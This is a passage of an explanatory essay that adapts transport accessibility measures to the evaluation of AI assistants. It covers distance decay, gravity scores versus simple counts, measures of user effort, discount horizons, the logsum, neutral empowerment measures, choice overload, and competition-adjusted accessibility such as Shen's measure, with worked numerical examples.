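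The logistic curve stays almost flat for short trips, drops fastest around its midpoint and then levels off near zero. Miller expects people to behave in roughly this way. They hardly care if a short trip takes a few more minutes, become much less willing to travel once a trip becomes a burden, and almost never make very long trips.

### Estimating decay from trips

Planners usually choose the curve that best fits the trips people make. Santana Palacios and El-geneidy (2022), in *Cumulative versus Gravity-based Accessibility Measures*, did this for public transport in Montreal:

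1. They took the number of commuters between each pair of small census areas from the 2016 census.
2. They calculated the travel time between each pair for every departure minute from 8 to 9 a.m., and kept the median.
3. They counted the commutes of each length, minute by minute.
4. For each length, they worked out the share of commutes that took longer.
5. They fitted several curves to these shares.

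If 30 per cent of commuters travel for more than an hour, a job an hour away gets a weight of about 0.3. The logistic curve accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the share of commuters who travel longer than a given time, and the popular exponential curve accounted for 80 per cent.

These shares depend on where the jobs are as well as how far people are willing to travel. A wider circle around a home usually contains more jobs, so people may make long trips because many of the jobs are far away. Santana Palacios and El-geneidy therefore fitted a second set of curves after dividing the number of trips by the number of jobs at each travel time. The exponential rate fell from 0.0185 to 0.0136 per minute, so a job an hour away gets a weight of 0.44 instead of 0.33.

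The right curve also depends on the kind of trip. *Towards a generalized accessibility measure for transportation equity and efficiency* (Verma, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) fitted separate curves to a 2017 US travel survey for driving, walking and cycling, and for five trip purposes, because the patterns differed so much.

### When observed trips mislead

Fitting the curve to observed trips assumes that people who travel little do not want to travel further. For people held back by poor access, the curve would understate how far they want to travel.

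Suppose the buses in a district are so unreliable that residents rarely travel for more than 20 minutes. A planner who fits an exponential curve to their trips might get a decay rate of 0.10 per minute. A proposed express line would put 1,000 jobs 40 minutes away, and at this rate those jobs would add only 18 to the district's score. At a rate of 0.02, typical of a district with good buses, they would add 449. The planner could reject the express line because the existing buses are bad.

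The bias can also be in the opposite direction. In Montreal, the exponential rate was 0.0176 for low-wage jobs and 0.0197 for other jobs, so distance appeared to deter low-wage workers slightly less. These workers may mind long commutes less, but they may also have fewer suitable jobs nearby or be unable to afford a home near work. The data don't show which explanation is right. The census table also covers only people who commute to a job, so it leaves out anyone who turned down a job because the bus took too long.

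An alternative is to decide how far people should have to travel instead of inferring it from how far they do travel. The German state of Bavaria has official targets for travel times to basic services, and Zacher and colleagues used them to assess access by different modes of transport. A target is a value judgement, but the public can debate it more easily than a coefficient fitted to commuting data. It also provides the justification that Miller finds missing from time limits.

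### The case for simple counts

Miller objects to simple counts, but they are easier to explain than gravity scores, and Santana Palacios and El-geneidy note that planners can measure them directly. In earlier surveys, planners named lack of knowledge and lack of data as the main barriers to using accessibility.

Counts also often agree with more elaborate scores. In Montreal, the correlation between counts and gravity scores reached 0.97 when the time limit was the average commute by public transport, 48.8 minutes. Gravity scores based on four different decay curves also had correlations above 0.97 with one another, so the exact shape of the decay mattered little. In *Resolving the accessibility dilemma*, Kapatsila, Santana Palacios and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison for both driving and public transport in eight Canadian cities, and found a correlation of about 0.90 when the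 limit was the average commute.

One mathematical reason to expect this agreement is that the two measures have the same total weight and differ only in how they spread it across travel times. One measure weights each travel time by the share of trips that take longer, and the area under that curve equals the average trip time. The other gives a weight of 1 to every minute up to the average trip time and 0 after that, so the area under its weights is also the average trip time.

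This is good evidence that a count can produce a reasonable map of job access across a city, but weaker evidence that it can reliably compare similar neighbourhoods. City centres score high and outskirts low on almost any measure, which raises the correlation even if many similar neighbourhoods change rank. The studies compared places at one point in time and did not test whether the measures give similar estimates of a project's effects, as in the bus line example. A limit based on the average commute also depends on observed travel, so it has the same bias as a fitted curve.

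Verma and colleagues are more critical of counts. They report that a 60-minute count overstates access by car in the Chicago area by as much as 800 per cent compared with a score that uses decay. No weight exceeds 1, so a count can never be lower than the decayed score for the same limit, and the size of the gap is therefore not very informative. More worryingly, the gap was largest in remote areas and smallest in the urban core, so a count makes the outskirts look better off relative to the centre than they do under decay. Verma and colleagues propose a compromise that applies decay up to a limit and ignores everything beyond it, so planners can still assess a 30-minute target. A destination that moves just past the limit still loses all its weight, but decay has already reduced that weight.

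### When the choice cannot change the ranking

In some cases, a planner can show that the choice of limit or curve makes no difference. Levinson (2026), in *When Are Impedance Choices Irrelevant?*, starts from the fact that any score with decay is a weighted sum of counts:

A = Σ_k N(t_k) × [f(t_k) − f(t_(k+1))]

The travel times at which new opportunities come within reach are t_1, t_2 and so on, in increasing order. N(t_k) is the number of opportunities within t_k, and the bracket is the drop in weight from t_k to the next time. After the last time, the weight is zero.

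The resident with three workplaces can reach 200 jobs within 10 minutes, 700 within 28 and 1,700 within 35. The weights at those times are 0.607, 0.247 and 0.174, so the drops from each weight to the next, and from the last to zero, are 0.360, 0.073 and 0.174. Multiplying each count by its drop and adding the results gives 72 + 51 + 295 = 418, the same gravity score as before.

Therefore, if one place has twice as many opportunities as another within every time limit, its score is twice as high under any decay curve. More generally, Levinson states that the choice of curve cannot change the ranking of two places if their counts are in the same proportion at every limit. His formula implies that a weaker condition is also enough to settle their order. If one place's count is at least as high as the other's at every limit, its score is at least as high too, however fast the weights fall.

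The order can change when the counts cross. Suppose place A has 60 opportunities 10 minutes away and another 20 at 40 minutes, while place B has 30 at 10 minutes and 110 at 40. A is ahead within 10 minutes, by 60 to 30, but B is ahead within 40 minutes, by 140 to 80. For exponential decay, Levinson gives the rate at which the two scores are equal:

θ* = ln[(far_B − far_A) / (near_A − near_B)] / (t_far − t_near)

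Here it is ln(90/30)/30, or about 0.037 per minute.

| Decay per minute | Time to lose half the weight | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | 35 minutes | 58 | 74 |
| 0.037 | 19 minutes | 46 | 46 |
| 0.050 | 14 minutes | 39 | 33 |

Place B scores higher at the rate fitted in Montreal, 0.0185, and place A scores higher at the rate used for the three workplaces, 0.05. The ranking can reverse only if B's advantage in opportunities at 40 minutes is larger than A's advantage at 10 minutes. If B had only 40 opportunities at 40 minutes, its total would be 70 against A's 80, and A would score higher at any rate of decay.

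Levinson suggests dividing each place's counts by its total before plotting them. If the curves are nearly parallel, the ranking is likely to be stable, and if they cross, it may reverse. When only the order of two places matters, the original counts are the better check, because the divided curves can cross even when one place is ahead at every limit.

### What an AI user spends

An evaluator of AI assistants has to replace minutes of travel with some measure of the user's effort. It has at least five parts:

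- Money, such as a subscription or a fee for each use.
- Time spent writing requests, waiting, and doing whatever the assistant can't do, such as signing a form or ringing the council.
- Failed attempts, including the work of undoing them.
- Skill in asking. A request that takes an experienced user one message may take a beginner ten.
- Checking the output, which can take longer than producing it.

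The last of these is easy to miss. Ellis and colleagues describe programmers who accept a large block of suggested code and then spend time fixing the one part that is wrong. Their participants deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted when they used the assistant trained to stop at real decisions. They also accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often, although it made 38 per cent fewer of them. Deleted characters are a useful sign of repair work, but they do not measure the time people spend reading correct code or the mistakes that nobody notices.

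Transport planners often convert money and time into a single generalised cost, and someone evaluating AI can do something similar. Suppose one assistant takes 6 minutes of the user's time per attempt, plus 4 minutes of checking, and succeeds half the time. If attempts are independent and the user always recognises a failure, success takes two attempts on average, or 20 minutes. Another assistant takes 9 minutes plus 4 of checking but succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so success takes about 14 minutes on average, less than with the first assistant even though each attempt takes longer.

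The evaluator should not add the expected time for retries to the delay, because Heitzig and Potham's goal-attainment capability already falls when attempts are likely to fail, and adding it would penalise the same failures twice. Money may need to be treated separately from time, because some people cannot pay a fee however little time the assistant takes.

Effort has to mean the user's effort, which AI benchmarks rarely record. In the web-browsing tests by Song and colleagues, the model o3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4o but took more steps, so its discounted reward was lower. That discount was based on the agent's steps, not the user's effort. If the user can do something else while the agent works, the extra steps matter to the user only through the added waiting time and cost.

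Usage logs have the same bias as observed trips. Someone who gives up after two messages may not care much about the goal, or may have learned that the assistant usually fails. People who never tried do not appear in the logs. Effective empowerment can have this bias too, because it depends on current behaviour. An evaluator can reduce the bias by giving participants paid time and help with a task, then recording how much effort success takes. The evaluator can also set a time budget in advance, for example by asking how long a tenant should have to spend to recover a deposit.

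### Discount factors and horizons

AI measures already include distance decay, usually as a discount factor. For effective empowerment, both *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* and Song and colleagues give a state k steps later a weight proportional to γ^k, where γ is the discount factor. This is exponential decay at a rate of ln(1/γ) per step. The weight halves about every 7 steps if γ is 0.9, and about every 69 steps if γ is 0.99.

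A discount factor is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says how long a step lasts. A step might be a keystroke, a message or a day, and a factor of 0.95 per keystroke implies far less patience than 0.95 per day. The evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by reporting how many minutes of the user's effort halve a goal's weight.

Other measures of empowerment use a fixed horizon, which works like a time limit. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) object, much as Miller does, that the choice of horizon is arbitrary. They also give an example in which empowerment depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even, so it never converges as the horizon grows. This can happen because empowerment is based on where an agent can be after exactly that many steps, whereas a planner counts everything reachable within the limit. The two measures agree if the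 agent can always stay put, as in the maze Salge and colleagues describe.

A very long horizon can make the measure useless. Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) calculated empowerment for every square of a simulated grid in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. With a horizon of 32 steps, the scores were almost the same everywhere, because an agent could get nearly anywhere from any square. They then added the scores for many horizons, giving longer ones less weight. In a grid where every move has a predictable result, this total is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the counts of reachable squares, much like Levinson's weighted sum of counts.

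They used these scores to train agents before teaching them to reach particular squares. How quickly the agents then learned depended heavily on the choice of horizon when the scores used only one, but hardly at all on the discount rate when the scores combined many horizons. This is a practical argument for gradual decay. The discount rate could still affect comparisons between assistants, since changing only the rate reverses the order of places A and B.

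Short horizons favour assistants that help with small, quick goals. Suppose one assistant lets a claimant attain only 4 small goals, such as understanding a letter, in 2 steps. Another needs 12 steps but lets her attain 10 larger ones, such as winning an appeal. With a horizon of three steps, the first assistant scores 4 and the second scores 0. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses this horizon throughout its test suite. Three steps may be reasonable on its grids, which are only five squares wide, but few important human goals can be reached within three steps. Under exponential decay with weights of γ^t, the quick assistant scores higher whenever γ is below about 0.91. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, with ζ = 2, it scores higher whenever γ is below about 0.96.

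### Plotting goals against effort

An evaluator can postpone the choice of a limit or discount rate, and sometimes avoid it altogether, by plotting the number of goals attained against the effort they take:

1. For each goal on the list, record how much effort participants needed to attain it with each assistant. Use the median, and mark the goal as unattained if fewer than half of them succeeded.
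2. For each assistant, plot the number of goals attainable within each amount of effort, from zero to the longest time tested.
3. Check whether the curves cross. If one assistant is never behind, its total is at least as high for any limit in that range and any decay curve that ends there, so there is no need to choose one.
4. If the curves cross, report where. Then calculate both scores for a wide range of decay rates and report the rates at which the order changes. Levinson's formula gives the answer directly when there are only two levels of effort. With more levels, the order can change several times.
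5. Repeat the comparison on many random resamples of the participants, drawn with replacement. Report how often each assistant stays ahead throughout and how often the curves cross.

If A and B were assistants and their opportunities were goals, A would be better for someone with ten minutes and B for someone with forty. Reporting both results is more useful than naming a single winner, because users differ in how much time they have.

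The test requires money and time to be converted into a single unit of effort, so the evaluator should repeat it with different exchange rates between them. It also gives every goal the same importance. For measures based on capabilities, an evaluator can instead plot how many goals reach each level of capability. If one assistant has at least as many goals as another at every level, it scores at least as high on Heitzig and Potham's measure for any ζ.

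The curves cover only the session lengths tested. Testers cannot learn from a two-hour session whether an assistant would have pulled ahead in the third hour, so the longest sessions should match the time people have for their most demanding goals.

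## Weighting opportunities by quality and fit

A resident may have a thousand jobs within reach and still find none that she could get or would want. Distance decay doesn't solve this problem, because it discounts jobs only for being far away. Miller points out that nearly all measures of job access in practical use assume that every job is worth the same to every worker.

### Matching jobs to workers

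An obvious remedy is to count only the jobs a person could do. Suppose a nurse and a warehouse worker share a flat near the clinic, the office park and the port. The table uses invented figures to split the jobs at each workplace by occupation.

| Workplace | Gravity weight | All jobs | Nursing jobs | Warehouse jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 0.607 | 200 | 60 | 5 |
| Office park | 0.247 | 500 | 5 | 20 |
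| Port | 0.174 | 1,000 | 20 | 600 |
| Gravity score | | 418 | 41 | 112 |

A nurse and a warehouse worker who live at the same address both have an unmatched score of 418. After matching, the warehouse worker has almost three times the nurse's access.

In *Inequitable job accessibility across educational and hukou groups in Beijing*, Sun and Fan (2018) matched groups of residents to sectors of the economy. They counted the jobs within 60 minutes by public transport from each of 246 subdistricts, then averaged the counts according to where each group lived. The average resident could reach 18.4 per cent of all jobs. Graduates with local residence permits could reach 48.3 per cent of jobs in finance, while migrants without degrees could reach 4.6 per cent of jobs in manufacturing.

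Those migrants could also reach 27.2 per cent of finance jobs. Multiplying these shares by the size of each sector gives about 117,000 finance jobs and 57,000 manufacturing jobs, so an unmatched count would include many jobs they had little chance of getting. Gazzé cites a study that found a similar pattern in 100 US metropolitan areas, where the typical commuter could reach fewer low- and middle-skill jobs by public transport.

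Matching people to jobs by sector is crude, since banks employ cleaners and factories employ engineers. Finer categories need data that planners often lack. Liu (2025) notes in *Transport equity assessment based on accessibility disparities in terms of multi-job opportunities* that existing assessments rarely measure access to specific opportunities for specific groups.

An AI assistant can change which opportunities suit a person. If it translates job advertisements and helps an applicant prepare for interviews, she may be able to get jobs that she could not have got alone. Excluding those jobs because she lacks the language would hide the assistant's effect. Evaluators should therefore judge fit separately with and without the assistant, and exclude only opportunities that are out of reach in both cases, such as a welfare benefit for which the claimant is ineligible.

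### Rating destinations

Matching removes jobs that a person could not take, but the remaining jobs can still differ greatly in quality. In *The dimensions of accessibility*, Bruno, Campanelli and colleagues (2025) propose "value" as a dimension of accessibility, alongside access to local services and access to more distant opportunities. Two neighbourhoods may have the same number of schools and restaurants within walking distance, but those in one neighbourhood may be much better. Good establishments tend to cluster in affluent areas, so a plain count probably understates the gap between rich and poor districts. Bruno and colleagues describe value only in outline and do not offer a formula for it.

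Quality is hard to include partly because the data are poor. *An Interactive Framework for Personalised Urban Accessibility Assessment* (Ghuriki and Chanti, 2025) maps Bengaluru using about 20,800 shops, services and other amenities, but its data do not distinguish a one-room clinic from a major hospital. User ratings could fill some of these gaps, although approval is an imperfect sign of quality.

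People also disagree about what is good. Ghuriki and Chanti let each user mark a type of amenity as wanted, required, unwanted or unacceptable, and tried their map with four invented residents. The ward of Domlur scored highest for a resident who wanted bars and restaurants nearby, but it lost more points than any other ward for a resident who wanted to avoid places selling alcohol. An average of the two scores would describe neither resident's situation.

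Personal preferences affected the results more than the choice of formula did. The four invented residents' rankings of Bengaluru's 198 wards had correlations of 0.93, 0.81, 0.76 and 0.62 with a common reference ranking. Switching between a time limit and gradual decay gave a correlation of 0.97. The comparison depends on how different the invented residents are, and the two who required a particular amenity diverged most from the reference. Still, an evaluator with limited time would probably learn more by asking people what they want than by refining the decay curve.

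### Diminishing returns

A second grocer is useful, but a twentieth adds almost nothing. Ghuriki and Chanti give a type of amenity with k examples within reach the value

1 − e^(−λk)

where λ (lambda) sets how quickly further examples stop mattering. At their middle setting, the first grocer is worth 0.5, the second adds 0.25 and the third adds 0.125. However many grocers there are, the total never exceeds 1. Users can also group amenities that serve the same purpose for them, such as cafés and restaurants, so that these share a single limit.

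In Bengaluru, this refinement made little difference. Recording only whether each type of amenity was present gave almost the same ranking of locations, with a correlation of 0.997, or 0.952 in the densest tenth of the city. One reason is that in 38.5 per cent of cases where a type was present, there was only one example of it.

Diminishing returns are likely to matter more for AI assistants, which can easily produce near-duplicates. Splitting a tenant's letter to her landlord into five tones raised the plain count from four goals to eight. If the five tones are treated as one group, the total rises only from 2 to 2.47, or by 23 per cent, at the middle setting, and by 8 per cent at the fastest setting that Ghuriki and Chanti offer.

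Even with diminishing returns, adding up different types of amenity lets a surplus of one make up for a lack of another. Restaurants can partly replace grocers, but not schools. Ghuriki and Chanti therefore set a location's score to zero if anything the user requires is missing. When the data are incomplete, this rule can give a zero to a location that has everything the user requires. For a profile that required daily essentials, 96.7 per cent of the city scored zero, largely because the map omitted most small shops. An evaluator who makes a goal essential should also be sure that the test for attaining it works.

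### The logsum

Transport economists can combine quality, fit and travel in one measure, the logsum. They start from a model of choice in which option j gives a person utility V_j + ε_j. V_j is the part an analyst can predict from travel time, pay and other features, and ε_j is a random part that represents individual taste. The person chooses the option with the highest total utility, and the analyst wants to know what that utility will be on average.

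In the standard model, the logit, the random parts are independent and the probability that any one of them is below x is exp(−e^(−x)). The best option has a value below x only if every option does, so the analyst multiplies the probabilities:

P(best ≤ x) = Π_j exp(−e^(V_j − x)) = exp(−e^(L − x)), where L = ln Σ_j e^(V_j)

This is the original distribution shifted by L, the logsum. The expected value of the best option is therefore L plus a constant of about 0.58, which analysts usually drop.

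One option with V = 0 gives a logsum of 0, and two such options give 0.69. The logsum rises because the person may happen to prefer the second option, even though it is no better on average. Adding a poor option with V = −3 to the first instead raises the logsum by only 0.05, whereas a count of options would rise by one in both cases.

The logsum can still overvalue duplicates. Ten identical shops with V = 0 have a logsum of 2.3, because in the model a person's taste for each shop is independent of their taste for the others. A nested version of the model groups similar options and multiplies each group's logsum by a number between 0 and 1. With a multiplier of 0.2, the value of the ten shops falls to 0.46.

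The logsum is the natural logarithm of Hansen's gravity score if the predictable utility of a workplace is V_j = ln O_j − 0.05c_j, where O_j is the number of jobs and c_j is the travel time in minutes. In that case, e^(V_j) = O_j e^(−0.05c_j), which is that workplace's term in the gravity score. For the three workplaces, the logsum is ln 418 = 6.04. Miller credits Alex Anas with showing in 1983 that the underlying gravity and logit models are identical when specified in the same way, and that fitting them to the same data gives the same parameters.

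The two measures always rank places in the same order, but the logsum makes it easier to see how to include quality. Suppose workers would travel 14 minutes longer for a job at the port than for an otherwise similar job elsewhere, because the port pays more. At 0.05 per minute, this adds 0.7 to the port's utility and roughly doubles its weight, raising its contribution from 174 discounted jobs to about 350. An evaluator could value a tenant's goals in the same way, by asking how much time the tenant would give up to attain each one.

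### Why ratios of logsums mean nothing

Miller warns that utility has no natural zero. Adding 10 to the utility of every option would raise every logsum by 10 without changing anyone's choices. Two districts with logsums of 5 and 10 would then have 15 and 20. The difference is still 5, but the second district no longer appears to have twice the accessibility of the first. The Celsius scale also has an arbitrary zero, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

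The size of a unit of utility is also arbitrary and can vary between models, so an analyst cannot directly compare logsums from two cities, or from separate models for rich and poor residents. Miller describes how to partly fix this by measuring how much the logsum changes when travel times change, then using that rate to convert utility into minutes. At a rate of 0.05 per minute, a gain of 0.69 is equivalent to about 14 minutes. Miller treats the converted scores as directly comparable, but dividing by a rate does not remove the arbitrary constant in each score. It is safer to compare changes in the scores, such as the gain from a new bus line.

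Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power has a similar problem. It does have a zero, which is the score of someone with exactly one certain, immediate goal. But if an evaluator splits every goal in two, scores of 2 and 4 bits become 3 and 5. The difference is still 2 bits, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.67. If a report used this ratio to say that one assistant makes people "twice as empowered" as another, the result would depend on how finely the evaluator divided the goals.

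### Measures that decline to weight

Most AI measures of empowerment leave out quality by design. Heitzig and Potham adopt an axiom called neutrality, under which a person's power depends on how many goals they can attain at each level of capability, not on which goals they are. A tenant's score would stay the same if her chance of recovering her deposit were swapped with her chance of changing the font in a letter. The axiom treats goals the way Pattanaik and Xu's rule treats options, except that it allows for differences in how attainable the goals are.

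*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also declines to guess what a person wants, but it offers a mathematical reason to expect that the person will benefit. Myers, Ellis and colleagues prove that

√E ≤ (β/e) J

E is effective empowerment, J is the person's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is about 2.718. The rationality parameter β (beta) describes how reliably the person chooses good actions. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at high values they almost always choose the best action.

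The proof links influence to reward in two steps. First, over a long horizon, a person's actions give an observer at most as much information about the future as about what the person wants. Second, the actions of someone who chooses in this way reveal what they want only if some actions serve it better than others. A person with a lot of influence must therefore be gaining something from their choices.

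Rearranging the inequality gives a minimum for the average reward, J ≥ (e/β)√E. With β = 3, an effective empowerment of 0.1 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.29, and 0.3 guarantees at least 0.50. But a higher minimum does not necessarily mean a higher average reward. A person's average reward could fall from 0.8 to 0.6 while the minimum rose from 0.29 to 0.50.

The theorem also needs strong assumptions. The horizon must be long, goals must be spread so evenly that the person's behaviour would cover every state of the world, and the person must choose according to the model of rationality. Every state must also remain reachable, which is false for a claimant who has missed the deadline for an appeal. Even if all this holds, J is an average over every reward the person might have had, so it does not guarantee anything about a particular person's goals.

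### For and against neutrality

The best argument for neutrality is that nobody knows other people's goals well enough to weight them. Goals change, and several goals can explain the same action, so an assistant that tries to infer them may guess wrong. Ellis and colleagues add that increasing empowerment favours actions that are useful for many purposes and so help the most people.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated cooking game. Across three kitchens, their assistant earned average scores of 72, 8.4 and 91, while one that inferred the cook's reward earned 60, 6.0 and 39. The reward-inferring assistant was a weak baseline, since one acting at random earned 59, 6.0 and 69. The cooks were also computer models, in kitchens where there was little to do except cook. It is easier for a neutral measure to work well there than in ordinary life, where people have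 no interest in most of the things they could do.

In ordinary life, trivial goals can swamp important ones. Suppose an evaluator's list contains recovering a deposit and eight ways to format a letter. Assistant A gives the tenant a capability of 0.9 for the deposit and lets her use two of the formats. Assistant B gives her 0.3 for the deposit but offers all eight formats. With ζ = 2 and equal weights, Heitzig and Potham's formula gives:

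- A: log2(0.9² + 2) = 1.5 bits
- B: log2(0.3² + 8) = 3.0 bits

Few tenants would prefer B, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the score if it divides some goals into many more variations than others. They suggest making every possible state of the world a goal, so that nobody has to write a list. The score would then depend on how finely the AI's model of the world distinguishes states, and B would still score higher if the model recorded fonts in detail.

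Sometimes people also want to give up options. Myers, Ellis and colleagues give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them far fewer choices of holiday. An assistant that only maximised their options might try to discourage them from having one.

### Weighting by likely goals

Heitzig and Potham describe a compromise between neutrality and guessing. An assistant could start with no view of what a person wants, then update a probability for each goal as it learns more. The measure would replace the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by these probabilities:

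log2 Σ_g p_g C_g^ζ

If all the probabilities are equal, situations rank as they do under the neutral measure. If one goal has a probability of 1, only that goal counts, and the assistant behaves as if it had been told the goal. A designer can choose a point between these two cases by changing how fast the probabilities adjust. Similarly, Myers, Ellis and colleagues say their argument can work for rewards that are not evenly spread if they add a correction favouring the states people are more likely to want.

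However, the probability that a person has a goal does not measure how much the goal matters to them. A tenant may format letters every week and try to recover a deposit once in ten years, yet care more about the deposit. Planners who weight destinations by how often people visit them can similarly undervalue hospitals, since most people rarely go to one. An evaluator should therefore multiply the probability of each goal by a separate estimate of its importance.

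In the deposit example, suppose all nine goals are equally likely and tenants say that recovering the deposit matters 20 times as much as any one format. Giving the deposit a weight of 20 and each format a weight of 1 changes the scores to 4.2 bits for A and 3.3 for B. A scores higher whenever the deposit's weight is above 8.3. This break-even weight is worth reporting because readers may find it easier to judge whether the deposit matters at least nine times as much as a format than to agree on an exact figure.

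### When more options lower the score

Heitzig and Potham's result on the best menu length starts from a person who wants one of k options, each leading to a different outcome. If the person's rationality is β, the probability that they pick the option they want is

e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Each extra option is another chance to pick the wrong one. To calculate power, the evaluator raises this probability to the power ζ, multiplies it by k and takes the logarithm. The result is highest at

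k ≈ (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1)

For β = 3 and ζ = 2, this is about 19.

| Options | Chance of getting the one wanted | Heitzig and Potham's measure | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 0.9 bits | 1.0 bits |
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits | 2.3 bits |
| 10 | 69% | 2.3 bits | 3.3 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits | 4.2 bits |
| 50 | 29% | 2.1 bits | 5.6 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits | 6.6 bits |

A person facing 100 options scores lower than one facing 5, while empowerment keeps rising.

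The highest-scoring menu in this table is still a poor one, because the person gets the wrong thing almost half the time. It scores highest because ζ = 2 gives reliability only moderate weight. With ζ = 4, the best menu has about 6 options and the person gets what they want 80 per cent of the time. With ζ = 1, the score would never fall as the menu grew. The result therefore depends on how much the evaluator cares about reliability as well as on people's mistakes.

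The best length is also very sensitive to β. With ζ = 2, it is about 6 for β = 2 and 54 for β = 4. A good search box or a sensible grouping of options could make mistakes rarer and allow a much longer menu. An evaluator who has not measured how often people choose wrongly cannot use the formula to recommend a length.

### Evidence on choice overload

Psychologists have studied a related effect, choice overload, in which people with too many options choose badly, regret their choice or give up. *Mate Choice Plurality, Choice Overload, and Singlehood* describes the best-known experiment, in which a grocery shop offered tastings of either 6 or 24 jams. Of the customers who saw 6 jams, 30 per cent bought one, compared with 3 per cent of those who saw 24.

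Later evidence is mixed. *On the advantages and disadvantages of choice*, a review of the research, reports that experimenters have replicated the effect with many products and tasks, and that its strength depends on the setting and the person. But some attempts to replicate it have failed. A 2010 meta-analysis by Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd pooled 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero, with large differences between studies. *Beyond Discrete Choices* describes the causes and consequences of overload as disputed.

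Very short menus also have drawbacks. In *Effects of Choice Set Sizes and Moderations of Anxiety and State Emotions*, people who could choose from 4 or 16 mental health exercises appeared more likely to practise one than people offered only one, and they were more satisfied with their decision.

These findings do not directly test Heitzig and Potham's result. The jam experiment recorded whether customers bought anything, whereas the formula assumes that everyone chooses and some choose wrongly. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* comes closer, since it cites evidence that people choose more randomly when they have more options. This supports the assumption that longer menus lead to more mistakes, but does not show which length is best.

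An evaluator can measure the effect for a particular assistant without settling the wider debate. The evaluator gives each participant a goal, such as finding a flat that meets certain requirements, and has the assistant present 4, 16 or 64 options, including a suitable one. Recording how many participants choose correctly, choose wrongly or give up shows whether a longer list helps and, if it does not, whether the problem to fix is wrong choices or giving up. People who are given a goal do not have to work out what they want, so some participants should also choose for themselves and say a week later whether they would choose the same option again.

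## Accounting for rivals and bystanders

When volunteers choose a flat in an experiment, others can still choose it, but in a real city each flat goes to one household and each job to one worker. These are rival opportunities, because one person's use leaves less for others. A simple count or gravity score includes a rival opportunity for everyone who can reach it, so a city's scores can count the same vacancy thousands of times.

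Suppose two towns each have 100 jobs and 200 workers, and nobody can travel between them. Each worker can reach 100 jobs. A new rail link then lets everyone reach both towns. Each worker can now reach 200 jobs, but 400 workers compete for them, so there is still only half a job per worker.

If the first town has 150 jobs and the second has 50, the link does change people's chances. Jobs per competing worker fall from 0.75 to 0.5 in the first town and rise from 0.25 to 0.5 in the second. The number of jobs that workers in the first town can reach still rises from 150 to 200, although they face more competition for each one.

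### Dividing jobs among the people who can reach them

Planners often correct for competition with a measure that Shen published in 1998. Soukhov, Páez and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing spatial availability, a singly-constrained measure of competitive accessibility*, trace its formula back to work by Weibull in 1976. The calculation has three steps:

1. For each workplace, add up the people who could travel there, giving less weight to those who live farther away.
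2. Divide the number of jobs at the workplace by this weighted number of people.
3. For each home, add up the resulting ratios for all workplaces, again giving less weight to distant ones.

As a formula, this is

a_i = Σ_j f(c_ij) × O_j / Σ_k P_k f(c_kj)

where P_k is the population of place k and the other symbols have the same meaning as in Hansen's measure. In the two equal towns, if every trip has a weight of 1, each workplace has 100 jobs for 400 people after the link opens, a ratio of 0.25. Every worker can reach both workplaces, so the score is 0.5.

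Shen's example has three towns and uses the weight e^(−0.1t), where t is the travel time in minutes. Each town is 15 minutes from its nearest job centre. Towns A and B are 30 minutes from each other's centres, and town C is 100 minutes from both.

| Town | Residents | Jobs at nearest centre | Hansen's measure | Shen's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50,000 | 100,000 | 27,292 | 1.34 |
| B | 150,000 | 100,000 | 27,292 | 0.89 |
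| C | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,240 | 1.00 |

Hansen's measure gives A and B the same score, although B has three times as many residents competing for jobs. It also gives the isolated town C less than a tenth of B's score, whereas Shen's measure ranks C above B.

Health planners use the same calculation, which they call the "two-step floating catchment area" method. In its simplest form, they draw a catchment around each clinic, such as everywhere within 30 minutes, and divide the number of doctors at the clinic by the number of people in the catchment. They then draw a catchment around each neighbourhood and add up the ratios of the clinics inside it. If one clinic has 5 doctors per 10,000 people and another has 2, a neighbourhood within reach of both scores 7 per 10,000.

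A ratio can hide how hard the opportunities are to reach. Soukhov and colleagues recalculated Shen's example with a decay rate of 0.6 instead of 0.1, which makes even a 15-minute trip very unattractive. Town A's score on Hansen's measure falls from 27,292 to 12, but its score on Shen's measure rises from 1.34 to 2.00. The higher decay rate also deters rivals from town B, so A's residents have two nearby jobs each, but hardly anyone is willing to travel to them. Similarly, an evaluator who reported only opportunities per competing person could give a high score to a grant scheme whose form is so difficult that few people apply. Reporting the adjusted and unadjusted scores together is safer.

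### Sharing out a fixed total

Soukhov and colleagues prefer to express the same result as a number of jobs. Their method divides each job centre's jobs among the towns in proportion to the towns' distance-weighted populations. Town A receives about 66,800 jobs, B 133,200 and C 10,000, which add up to the 210,000 jobs in the region. Dividing each town's jobs by its population gives Shen's scores again.

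This method relies on balancing factors, which are multipliers that make a model's results add up to a known total. Alan Wilson used them in 1971 to predict flows of trips between places. Soukhov, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *A family of accessibility measures derived from spatial interaction principles*, apply them to accessibility and obtain four related measures:

- The unconstrained measure is Hansen's, with no fixed total.
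- The total-constrained measure multiplies all of Hansen's scores by the same number, so that they add up to the opportunities in the region.
- The singly-constrained measure divides the opportunities at each destination among the people competing for them. Per head, it equals Shen's measure.
- The doubly-constrained measure also fixes how many opportunities each place's residents take up, so it predicts who goes where.

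An example with 490 doctors in three zones illustrates the first three. Zones 1 and 3 are close together, while zone 2 is a more remote suburb. The weight is 1/t³.

| Zone | Residents | Doctors based there | Unconstrained | Total-constrained | Singly-constrained | Doctors per 10,000 residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 160 | 0.219 | 172 | 133 | 33.4 |
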